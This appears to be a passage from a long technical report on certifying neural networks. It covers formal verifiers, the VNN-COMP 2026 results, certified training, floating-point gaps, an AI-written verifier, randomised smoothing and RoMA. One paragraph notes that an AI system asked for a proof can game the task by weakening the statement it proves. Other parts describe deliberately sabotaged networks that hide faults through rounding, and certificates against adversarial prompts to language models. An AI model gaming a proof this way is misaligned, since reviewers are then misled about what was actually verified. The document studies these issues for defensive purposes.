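y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the interval for y runs from 0 to 2. But y cannot exceed 1, because at least one of the two ReLUs always outputs zero. The interval is too wide because it is calculated as if the two ReLUs were independent, when both depend on the same x.

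Linear bounds keep track of the shared input by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Suppose a ReLU's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. The line that joins the ReLU's outputs at the two ends never dips below the ReLU in between:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which is exact. The verifier can use any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 as a lower bound on the ReLU. The leading tools adjust these slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible.

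Straight-line bounds are usually looser than the network's true range, though. The network g = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never outputs more than 0.5 over the same range of x, but the best lines give only the bound g ≤ 0.75. If the requirement is that g stays below 0.6, these bounds can't show whether the network meets it.

Branch and bound closes such gaps by picking a ReLU that could be either active or inactive and considering the two cases separately. In the first example, if x is at least zero, ReLU(−x) is zero and ReLU(x) equals x, so even plain intervals give y ≤ 1. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is zero and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so y ≤ 1 holds in both cases. Splitting on the sign of x and then applying linear bounds also proves g ≤ 0.5.

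If the bounds for a case are still too loose, the verifier splits it again on another undecided ReLU. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, and because the problem is NP-complete, nobody expects a method that always avoids this growth. But the verifier drops a case as soon as its bounds are tight enough, and a graphics processor can work on many cases at once.

Many tools first look for a counterexample, since a single one disproves robustness. They start from a permitted image and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that most reduces the correct answer's lead over the alternatives.

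### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Research groups and companies propose benchmarks, which are sets of related questions. The organisers run every verifier on rented cloud machines of equal cost. The 2026 competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, had 13 verifiers and 3,373 questions in the main track. The average time limit ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the benchmark.

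A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores zero if it runs out of time. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each of the 24 benchmarks gets 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total.

| Place | Verifier | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
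| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,150 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,056 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 451 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), comes from a team led by the University of Illinois and combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound. It also won the year before, against six other tools, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

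Splitting greatly increases the number of proofs. Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline that looks for counterexamples and then applies linear bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, although part of the difference may be because it ran without a graphics processor.

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the main-track questions, but a developer with a new network shouldn't expect the same. A third of the questions came from a single benchmark with very small networks. Some proposers had removed questions that were too easy, and some had removed most of those with counterexamples. Teams can also tune their tools to individual benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN's own team proposed seven of the 24.

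### Large networks and small changes

The networks in the competition vary enormously in size, and so do the changes they have to withstand. These are α,β-CROWN's results on five of the benchmarks:

| What the network classifies | Parameters | Permitted change | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos (VGG16) | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole picture | 18 | 0 | 0 |
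| Small photos (vision transformers) | about 70,000 | Every pixel by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Objects in a room | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Camera movement of about 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Every pixel, at five radii | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sentences typed to a chatbot | about 4,000 | Rewording | 418 | 662 | 0 |

VGG16, an image classifier, was the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties. Many of these properties allow only a few pixels to change. Most ReLUs then stay either active or inactive for every allowed input, so the verifier has few ReLUs to split into cases, even in a network with many parameters.

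A small network can also be hard to verify. Li and Nguyen's program Relusplitter rewrites a network to have more undecided ReLUs while computing exactly the same function. On a benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled all 120 questions, but PyRAT settled only 94. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether an authority could get a proof. The number of undecided ReLUs is a better guide, and it depends on the perturbation radius and on how the developer built and trained the network.

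Transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots and many vision systems, remain difficult to verify because they contain operations more complicated than ReLUs. The α,β-CROWN team shrank its two vision transformers to two and three layers to make verification possible. These networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly, so the 123 successful proofs concern models too inaccurate for use in a car.

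For the objects in a room, α,β-CROWN found six counterexamples to robustness under camera movements that no robot could avoid. These may not be real failures, because the benchmark computes the range of values that each pixel takes during the movement and then lets all the pixels vary independently. A counterexample can therefore be a picture that no camera position would produce. The 93 proofs still hold for real camera movements, because they cover the real pictures along with many impossible ones.

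The traffic-sign results are more worrying. Most weights in these networks are +1 or −1, which lets the networks run on cheap, low-power hardware, and the best one recognises 96% of German test signs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 questions, and no tool proved robustness for the other nine. Nobody has therefore shown any of these networks to be robust on any of the chosen signs, even at the smallest of the five radii.

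The sentence benchmark is the closest to medicine. It tests two small networks, one trained on medical questions and the other on questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the small network then classifies. Each test uses the smallest box that contains the lists for several rewordings of a sentence, and the network must give the same answer everywhere in that box. The networks were trained to resist such changes but failed in 662 of 1,080 cases. Some points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so this count overstates how often a real rewording would change the answer. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

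### Training networks to be provable

Ordinary training aims only at correct answers, and the resulting networks often have too many undecided ReLUs for a verifier to reach a result. Certified training uses the bounds during training. At each step, the training program estimates the worst outputs that could occur anywhere in the region around a picture, then adjusts the weights so that the right answer still gets the highest score in that worst case.

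Kaulen proposed a competition benchmark based on six networks that he had trained this way. Before the competition, he ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny photos in ten classes, such as cats and lorries, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Pictures and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Checks out of time |
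|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

In the first row, the network misclassifies 16.5% of the unmodified images. It classifies about 11% correctly, but a counterexample exists nearby. Robustness is undecided for another 6.6%. Training for a radius of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowers standard accuracy by 26 percentage points, even though a change of 8/255 is still faint in a photo.

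Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks ran out of time, after using about 35 days of computing. The undecided pictures can also distort comparisons between networks. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the normal network, but if all the undecided pictures were in fact robust, the wide network would score 74.6% and the normal one 72.6%. A developer who needs a certificate might reasonably choose the network that is easier to prove robust, even though the other could be more robust.

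Part of the loss of accuracy comes from the task itself. Suppose blood test results are evenly spread between 0 and 100, and patients are ill if their true result is above 50. A classifier with its threshold at 50 is always right when given the true results. But if the classification must stay the same when a result is off by up to 5, no classifier can be both correct and robust for more than 90% of patients, because errors of that size can move the results of the other 10% across the boundary.

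Standard accuracy also falls if pictures from a rare class lie close to pictures from a common one. If a few cats look almost exactly like many of the dogs, a network can be robust on those dogs only by classifying the cats as dogs. In a hospital, the rare class might be a dangerous disease that resembles a harmless one, and training for robustness could make the network miss the dangerous disease.

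Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimated how much such overlaps limit any classifier, regardless of training method. For CIFAR-10, they calculated a maximum certified accuracy of 67.49%, while the best published result in their comparison was 62.84%. The maximum falls as the radius grows. Its exact value is less reliable than the argument that overlap limits accuracy, because it depends on an estimate of how far the classes overlap, which nobody can observe directly.

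The rest of the lost accuracy comes from loose bounds. In the earlier example, interval bounds put the largest value of y at 2, although y never exceeds 1. Training with these bounds would penalise the network for an output it can't produce and push the weights towards something simpler. The same happens in large networks, where many useful combinations of neurons look unsafe only because the bounds are loose. Tighter bounds could recover this part of the accuracy.

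Published figures for certified accuracy may also be too high. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) finds that, on CIFAR-10, training settings chosen on the test pictures almost always gave better results than settings chosen on separate pictures. It concludes that earlier reports were "substantially inflated". The individual proofs are still valid, but a smaller share of new pictures would have one. An authority can avoid this by keeping its test pictures secret from the developer.

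Local robustness covers only the pictures that have been checked, so a car would have to run the verifier on each new picture, and it can't wait 1,000 seconds for a result. A fast check with bounds alone could work in some cases, but it would prove robustness for fewer pictures, and the car would still need a safe way to handle the rest.

### Wrong answers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in 2026. Agate, a new entry, gave 955 wrong answers, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. The organisers' totals count invalid or missing counterexamples together with false proofs. The difference matters for certification because an invalid counterexample could delay a safe product, while a false proof could let a dangerous one through.

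Most of the benchmark questions have no correct answer known in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample, and if it holds up, they mark the claimed proof as wrong. A false proof therefore usually escapes notice unless another tool finds a counterexample. α,β-CROWN has a good record, with one known error among more than 3,000 answers, but the actual number of errors could be higher.

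A tool can have few recorded errors without proving its answers. SobolBox samples a network's outputs at many points, looks for the most extreme ones, and reports that the property holds if none of them violates it. Its developer, Das, states that these answers are not sound. SobolBox nevertheless earned credit for 204 "proofs", and the organisers marked only two of its answers wrong. Most of the guesses were apparently right, but an authority could not tell which ones.

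On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The 77 extra proofs could be an advance, but they need independent confirmation because ACT gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks. The proposers of the vision transformer benchmark also warn that it may not reveal unsound tools, because they removed most of the questions with counterexamples.

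Two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. One translates logic puzzles with known answers into networks, much as the proof of NP-completeness does, and it exposed all 14 of SuperSimple's errors. The other, SoundnessBench, includes counterexamples that ordinary search methods are unlikely to find. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on it, and α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer was also on this benchmark. Such tests can reveal that a verifier is unreliable, but passing them doesn't prove that it will be correct on other networks.

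### Real numbers and real hardware

Even a correct proof may apply to slightly different arithmetic from what the product performs. A typical computer stores each number in 32 bits and rounds after every operation. Rounding can make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c), and the order of additions can change with the hardware, the software library or the number of pictures processed at once.

Manino and colleagues give the example of x/(|x| + 1), a function that some networks use instead of sigmoids (S-shaped functions) because it takes less computation. Mathematically, the function never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at a value of x about three millionths higher. A patient's risk score could therefore fall on the device as a symptom worsens, even if a proof shows that this never happens in the mathematical model. A difference this small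 rarely matters, but it can change the answer if two scores are nearly equal.

The competition had to deal with this problem too, because a verifier might find a counterexample that barely violates the property, while the organisers' computer calculates a slightly different output that doesn't. Under the 2026 rules, such a counterexample earns full points if the output is within 0.0001 of a violation, but it can't be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

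Contradictory answers can therefore both count as correct, and the published totals show that this happened. One benchmark concerns adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the car ahead. α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 34 of its 50 questions and counterexamples for the other 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one question must have received both a proof and a counterexample, yet all three tools got full credit for every answer. The rule is a sensible compromise for a contest, but a certification authority would have to find out which answer is true of the computer in the car.

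Rounding can also hide deliberate faults. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) modified a network that recognises handwritten digits so that it behaved normally under some kinds of arithmetic and misclassified almost everything under others. Every verifier they tested failed to detect at least one of these faults, including an earlier tool on which α,β-CROWN builds. They also proved that the usual bounds, though sound for exact numbers, may not contain the deployed network's outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this difference between the network in exact arithmetic and the deployed network an "implementation gap".

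These networks were sabotaged, and an honest developer is very unlikely to produce one by accident. But an authority can't assume that every supplier is honest or that nobody has tampered with a network. Szász and colleagues don't offer a finished solution, but they expect that a sound verifier will need the exact precision, rounding and order of operations used in the product. These are much easier to keep fixed on a dedicated computer in an aircraft or a scanner than on a shared cloud service. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which lets engineers put a firm limit on the rounding error.

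One could instead verify the code that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs and incorrect ones on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools have improved, partly because an earlier version of this benchmark exposed their faults, but they still can't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Other researchers are instead adapting verification methods designed for neural networks, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

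### Proofs that a second program can check

An authority doesn't have to trust a verifier if the verifier outputs a proof that a simpler program can check. In the x ≥ 0 case of the first example, y = x and x ≤ 1, and adding these gives y ≤ 1. A counterexample would need y > 1, so none exists in this case. The proof file only has to record which inequalities to combine and what to multiply each one by, and the checker repeats the sum. Farkas's lemma guarantees that such a combination exists whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. For a whole network, the file contains one sum for each case in the verifier's proof.

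Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a checker of this kind for the proofs that Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, produces. A bug in Marabou's search could still waste time, but a false proof should fail the check. The checker is also a program, but it is much easier to examine than a verifier because it doesn't search for anything.

The main drawback is the length of the proofs. If a verifier needed a million cases, the proof file has to cover all of them, and someone has to store and check it. The competition doesn't yet require such files, although Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal. Proof assistants, which mathematicians use to check theorems, would offer even stronger guarantees, but they weren't built for objects of this size. Daggitt (2026), who helped design the new language for stating requirements, warns that just writing a network down in a proof assistant may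 crash the program.

A checked proof holds only for the arithmetic the verifier assumed. If the proof treats the weights as exact real numbers, rounding can still lead the product to a different answer, even when the checker has confirmed every step.

### A verifier written by AI

Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, is almost entirely the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used the agent to create the verifier over two months. They call Vibecheck "vibe-coded", a term for software that a developer describes in ordinary language and accepts from the AI with little or no review. It scored 97% as many points as α,β-CROWN, which a large team has developed over years, and the organisers found no wrong answers among its 3,108. The same laboratory's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh with 58 wrong answers.

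Bak is an expert who has helped organise the competition for years, so the result doesn't mean that anyone could have done this. Vibecheck mostly combines techniques that other researchers had published, though its developers think its branch-and-bound method may be new. They could also test it on benchmarks from earlier years, which gave the AI a clear target. Still, the result is strong evidence that writing a good verifier is no longer a major obstacle.

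If programming becomes cheap, a company could commission a verifier for its own network design instead of waiting for a general tool to support it. Some special designs already allow much faster verification methods than ordinary networks do. A certification authority could also commission its own verifier and compare the results with the applicant's. But the two verifiers would be less independent than they look if the same AI model wrote both from the same published papers. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and two programs from one AI model may well have even more in common.

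Aviation's usual evidence would be hard to provide for a verifier written by AI. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that AI-written code arrives with "no certification-grade evidence", and proposes passing it through a separate chain of modelling and verification. A shorter route for a verifier is to produce a proof that an independent checker can check. If the checker accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier, or whether anyone understands it. AI could also write the checker and prove it correct, and people would then mainly have to examine exactly what had been proved.

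That last task is easy to get wrong. For AI-written code that comes with formal proofs, *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes checks for missing requirements, trivially true requirements, and commands that bypass the proof. An AI system that has to deliver a proof can succeed by weakening the statement it proves. For the networks in this section, it might choose a radius so small that nothing changes, or a range of inputs that no real picture falls into. A checker would accept either proof because both are valid.

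Faster programming also doesn't remove the search. On the benchmark with certified training, Vibecheck left 27 of 60 questions undecided and α,β-CROWN left 22. AI may well find better bounds and better ways to split, which would reduce both the waiting time and the accuracy loss that comes from crude bounds. It can't raise the limit that comes from overlapping classes, because that limit applies to every classifier. If two patients whose scans differ by less than the radius have different diseases, no network can classify both scans correctly and be robust on both.

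## Statistical certificates and how they perform

An exact verifier needs the network's weights and may never finish on a large network. A statistical certificate only requires running the network many times and counting the results, so it can be used on networks of any size and on commercial models whose weights are secret. However, the certificate can be wrong by chance, with a probability that the tester chooses in advance, and it depends on how the tester draws the samples. How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the tester concludes from the samples. Randomised smoothing uses the samples to support a guarantee for every input within some distance of the original. RoMA, the tool that Levy and Perl want regulators to adopt, uses them to estimate how often random disturbances cause errors.

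### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a more stable one. A program makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each copy, classifies them all, and gives the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma) in each colour value, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restate the theorem behind the method, which dates from 2019. If a noisy copy gets the most common answer with probability p, and p is above one half, that answer stays the same for every picture within a radius

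R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all colour values.

To see why the formula works, suppose a flat boundary separates the pictures a network calls "pedestrian" from all others. If a picture is on the pedestrian side at distance d from the boundary, a noisy copy stays on that side with probability Φ(d/σ). If 99% of copies stay, d must be 2.33σ, or 1.16. Any change smaller than d leaves the picture and more than half of its noisy copies on the pedestrian side. The theorem shows that a flat boundary is the worst case, so the radius is safe for boundaries of any shape.

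The program has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.9865 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius shrinks to 1.11. Even if all 10,000 agree, the radius can't exceed 1.60. Using σ = 0.5 on large photos, Sun and colleagues certified 34.8% at a radius of 1.5, but the limit is below 2.0, so they certified none there. Reaching 2.0 would take about 220,000 copies in complete agreement.

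At 99.9% confidence, one picture in 1,000 might get too large a radius, compared with aviation's one in a billion. Lowering that risk to one in a billion would cut the largest possible radius with 10,000 copies only from 1.60 to 1.43. The tester has to show a clear majority, which takes far fewer samples than showing that failures are extremely rare.

The guarantee covers every change within the radius, including one chosen by an attacker, but it applies only to the majority vote, so the product has to run the vote as well. As with any proof of local robustness, the certified answer may still be wrong.

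### Accuracy and cost on large photos

Noise with σ = 0.5 makes a photo hard to recognise, and ordinary classifiers do badly on it. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) cleaned each noisy copy before classifying it, using a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by removing noise. This required no retraining. Later researchers also trained the classifier on the cleaned pictures. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) describes a way to leave out pictures whose subject the diffusion model had changed. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for the noise that misled the classifier most and trained on that. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection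 of photos in 1,000 classes.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original smoothing (2019) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% | not reported |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

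The figures in the last row come from only 100 photos, so the margin of error at the smallest radius is about 9 percentage points either way. The lead over the 71.9% result, which came from 1,000 photos, could easily be due to chance.

Each row also combines the best results from models with different noise levels, but a product has to use one model. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, raising the noise level σ from 0.5 to 1.0 made it possible to certify 24% of photos at a radius of 2.0, but accuracy on unaltered photos fell from 74.4% to 56%. They propose letting a second network choose the noise level for each picture, and prove that the guarantee still holds if that choice is the same everywhere within the radius. Their proofs are available in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The resulting system reduces the tradeoff but doesn't eliminate it. It kept 74% accuracy on unaltered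 photos but certified only 17% at a radius of 2.0.

These radii are smaller than they look. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or 1.73, which is already more than the radius of 1.16 in the worked example. An ImageNet photo of the usual size has 224 × 224 pixels and three colours, or 150,528 values. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over all of them shifts each value by about three-quarters of one brightness step out of 255. Allowing every value to change by two full steps takes a radius of about 3, at which the best certified accuracy in the table is 29%. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure, and these figures support that claim for large photos.

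Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. On one powerful graphics card, Sun and colleagues needed an average of 14 seconds to certify a tiny CIFAR-10 photo with 10,000 copies, and 23 seconds with the second network. That is too slow for a moving car. The car's system could instead classify by a vote over 100 copies and decline to answer when the vote is close, but its answers would not have a useful radius.

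Some methods are faster because they replace most of the samples with approximations. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the network as linear near each picture and calculates the effect of noise directly, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues do not use a vote in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026). An existing network condenses each picture into a shorter list of numbers. Their classifier models the typical examples of each class as an ellipsoid and picks the class that best fits the list, and a formula then gives the radius. Their guarantee about accuracy weakens as real pictures depart from the assumed shapes, so an authority would have to check how well the shapes fit the pictures a product will process.

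### RoMA and the proposal for regulators

Levy and Perl want an authority to decide publicly, before testing starts, how often the system may fail and which disturbances it must withstand. They compare setting the acceptable failure rate to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society tolerates in return for mobility. The developer then tests the system with RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment).

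*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) describes the procedure. A program makes, say, 1,000 copies of a picture with random changes no larger than ε. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It then tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, the program applies a transformation that often makes skewed data look normal, and tests again. If the scores still fail, it stops without a result. Otherwise it fits a normal curve and calculates how much of it lies above a confidence threshold.

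In one example, the scores of 10,000 copies averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 4% of the fitted curve lies beyond it, and the picture's robustness score is about 96%. Wrong answers with confidence below the threshold don't count as failures, because Levy and Katz expect the system to warn its operator when it is unsure. An authority would therefore have to set this threshold as well as the acceptable failure rate. Levy and Perl use the symbol δ for both, which makes the need to set two values easy to miss.

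A second tool, gRoMA, repeats the procedure for many pictures of one category and averages the scores. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tried it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 800,000 parameters, using 100 pictures per category. The averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. Separate scores are useful because some mistakes are more serious than others. Levy and Katz suggest that a buyer of a traffic-sign reader might demand a higher score for stop signs than for parking signs.

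Levy and Perl illustrate their framework with an automatic emergency brake that has to recognise pedestrians. They allow one failure in a billion operating hours, aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, and divide this budget among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor:

ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + ω₃P₃ ≤ 10⁻⁹

Each P is the failure rate under one disturbance, and each ω is the share of the time that disturbance is present. In an invented example, noise is always present, glare is present 5% of the time and scratches 1%. The authority could allow 0.4 failures per billion hours under noise, 8 under glare and 20 under scratches, because 0.4 + 0.05 × 8 + 0.01 × 20 = 1. If the brake exceeded only the limit for glare, the developer would know to retrain it on glare. Levy and Perl report no measurements for such a brake, so nobody knows whether a real one could pass.

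RoMA also estimates a failure rate per picture rather than per hour, and a camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 in an hour. If one misclassified picture counted as a failure, the network could misclassify only about one picture in 10¹⁴. A real brake would combine several pictures before acting, which relaxes this requirement, but the tester would then need to know how often a mistake persists from one picture to the next.

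A more serious problem is that gRoMA tests only pictures that the network classifies correctly before any disturbance. If the brake misses a pedestrian on a clear day, that picture is left out of the test and doesn't lower the score. The classifier in the CIFAR-10 experiment got 6.3% of its test pictures wrong, yet every category scored above 99.5%. An authority would need a separate limit on mistakes with undisturbed pictures.

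### Is RoMA accurate enough for rare failures?

Levy and Perl's main evidence for RoMA's accuracy is a comparison in which its results were within 1% of exact ones. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) made this comparison on six small artificial networks. Its exact program divided up the space of inputs to determine what share of them broke a requirement, which ranged from 10.6% to 95%. The program ran out of time after 24 hours on all five aircraft collision-avoidance networks, so the comparison doesn't cover them, although Levy and Perl's summary gives the impression that it does. RoMA took at most 16 minutes on each of those five, but nobody knows how accurate its answers were.

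On the collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates of the failure rate ran from 0.8% to 2.8%, so an error of one percentage point could exceed the whole rate. An error of that size is also ten million times aviation's limit of one in a billion. Counting failures among 10,000 random inputs would usually come within one percentage point too. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether RoMA's fitted curve can estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample, which is what distinguishes RoMA from a simple count.

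On a normal curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations above the average, while the highest of 1,000 samples typically lies only just over three above it, so the tester has no data in the region that determines the result. Suppose one random disturbance in a million makes the network confidently wrong. A test with 1,000 samples would miss this 99.9% of the time, and the scores it collected might fit a normal curve very well. RoMA could then report one failure in a billion when the true rate was a thousand times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing a narrow but catastrophic weakness would lead to false certification.

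The normal curve often fits badly even where there are data. Levy and Katz found that fewer than 13% of CIFAR-10 test pictures gave normally distributed scores before the transformation. After it, RoMA produced a result for about 90% of the pictures in one experiment. When the scores don't fit, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing or redefining the set of disturbances until the scores do. That is risky because what the product must withstand then depends on what the method can test. If a brake's scores fit the curve for light glare but not for strong glare, a certificate for light glare would leave out the more dangerous case.

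The tester also needs to allow for having tried only some of the possible pictures. For this, gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality. If every score lies between a and b, the probability that the average of n scores is too high by at least t is no more than

e^(−2nt²/(b − a)²)

A robustness score can lie between 0 and 1. With 100 pictures and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the formula gives a probability of 61%, which is useless as a guarantee. The published probabilities for gRoMA are all below 0.16% because its developers assumed a much narrower range, five standard deviations either side of the average, and estimated that range from the same pictures. One unusual kind of pedestrian with a very low score could break that assumption. Even if the assumption holds, a score of 99.91% with a tolerance of 5 points is compatible with a failure rate of 5%.

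Levy and Perl note that developers can use the inequality to calculate how many samples they need, but they don't give the number for their own example. For a limit of one in a billion and 99% confidence, it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. If the tests produce no failures, a simpler bound applies and requires only 4.6 billion. It isn't feasible to collect that many flight hours, but it is feasible to test that many altered copies of a small picture. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics processor, and at that speed 4.6 billion images would take about 65 days. Counting failures this way gives better evidence than fitting a curve, because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. But even billions of altered copies of 100 photos reveal little about how the system will handle a pedestrian in a new photo.

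RoMA's disturbances are random, and Levy and Perl explicitly exclude deliberate attacks, which can have a much larger effect. For example, a score might add up all 3,072 colour values of a small picture, with weights of equal size. If each value changes at random by up to ε, most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who changes every value by ε in the harmful direction moves the score 96 times as far as a typical random change does. Smoothing also covers the attacker's change if it lies within the certified radius.

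Levy and Perl also leave fairness to other methods, although sampling can measure gaps between groups, such as a difference in how often a model misses illness in women and in men.

The two-stage framework could be useful even without RoMA's fitted curve. For a system that may fail once in 1,000 cases, an independent laboratory could collect new pictures under the agreed conditions, count every mistake, and repeat the test after each update.

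### Certificates for language models

Language models are far too large for exact verifiers to handle, and they can be very sensitive to wording. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases after minor changes to the prompt.

Levy, Ashrov and Katz applied RoMA to a model with 110 million parameters that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a normal distribution for 82% of sentences, and the model's average robustness was 97.2%. When they introduced typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation. RoMA's robustness estimate of 94.4% was still close to the exact figure of 94.6%, which they obtained by trying every possible replacement of a single letter. The method can apparently work even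 when the scores are not normally distributed, at least when the model fails as often as one time in twenty.

Smoothing also works for text, but it takes a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to guarantee that a system still recognises a harmful request after an attacker changes some of the words or adds more at the end. Each request requires a million random variations. The full set of experiments, with 50 requests per configuration, took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. Each certificate has 99% confidence, so if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 is wrong could be as high as 40%. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) reports that unmodified models can be certified against unintentional changes only for certain tasks and to a limited extent.

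Other certificates estimate how often a model does something undesirable. *Lumos* (2025) bounds the probability that a model reveals private data, with 95% confidence, from 50 prompts. For one version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, the lower bound averaged 0.39 and the upper bound 0.90 over ten specifications. A regulator could hardly base a decision on so wide a range. A simpler calculation from one sampled answer per prompt gave 0.94 to 0.99, above that range, so the result depends heavily on the method.

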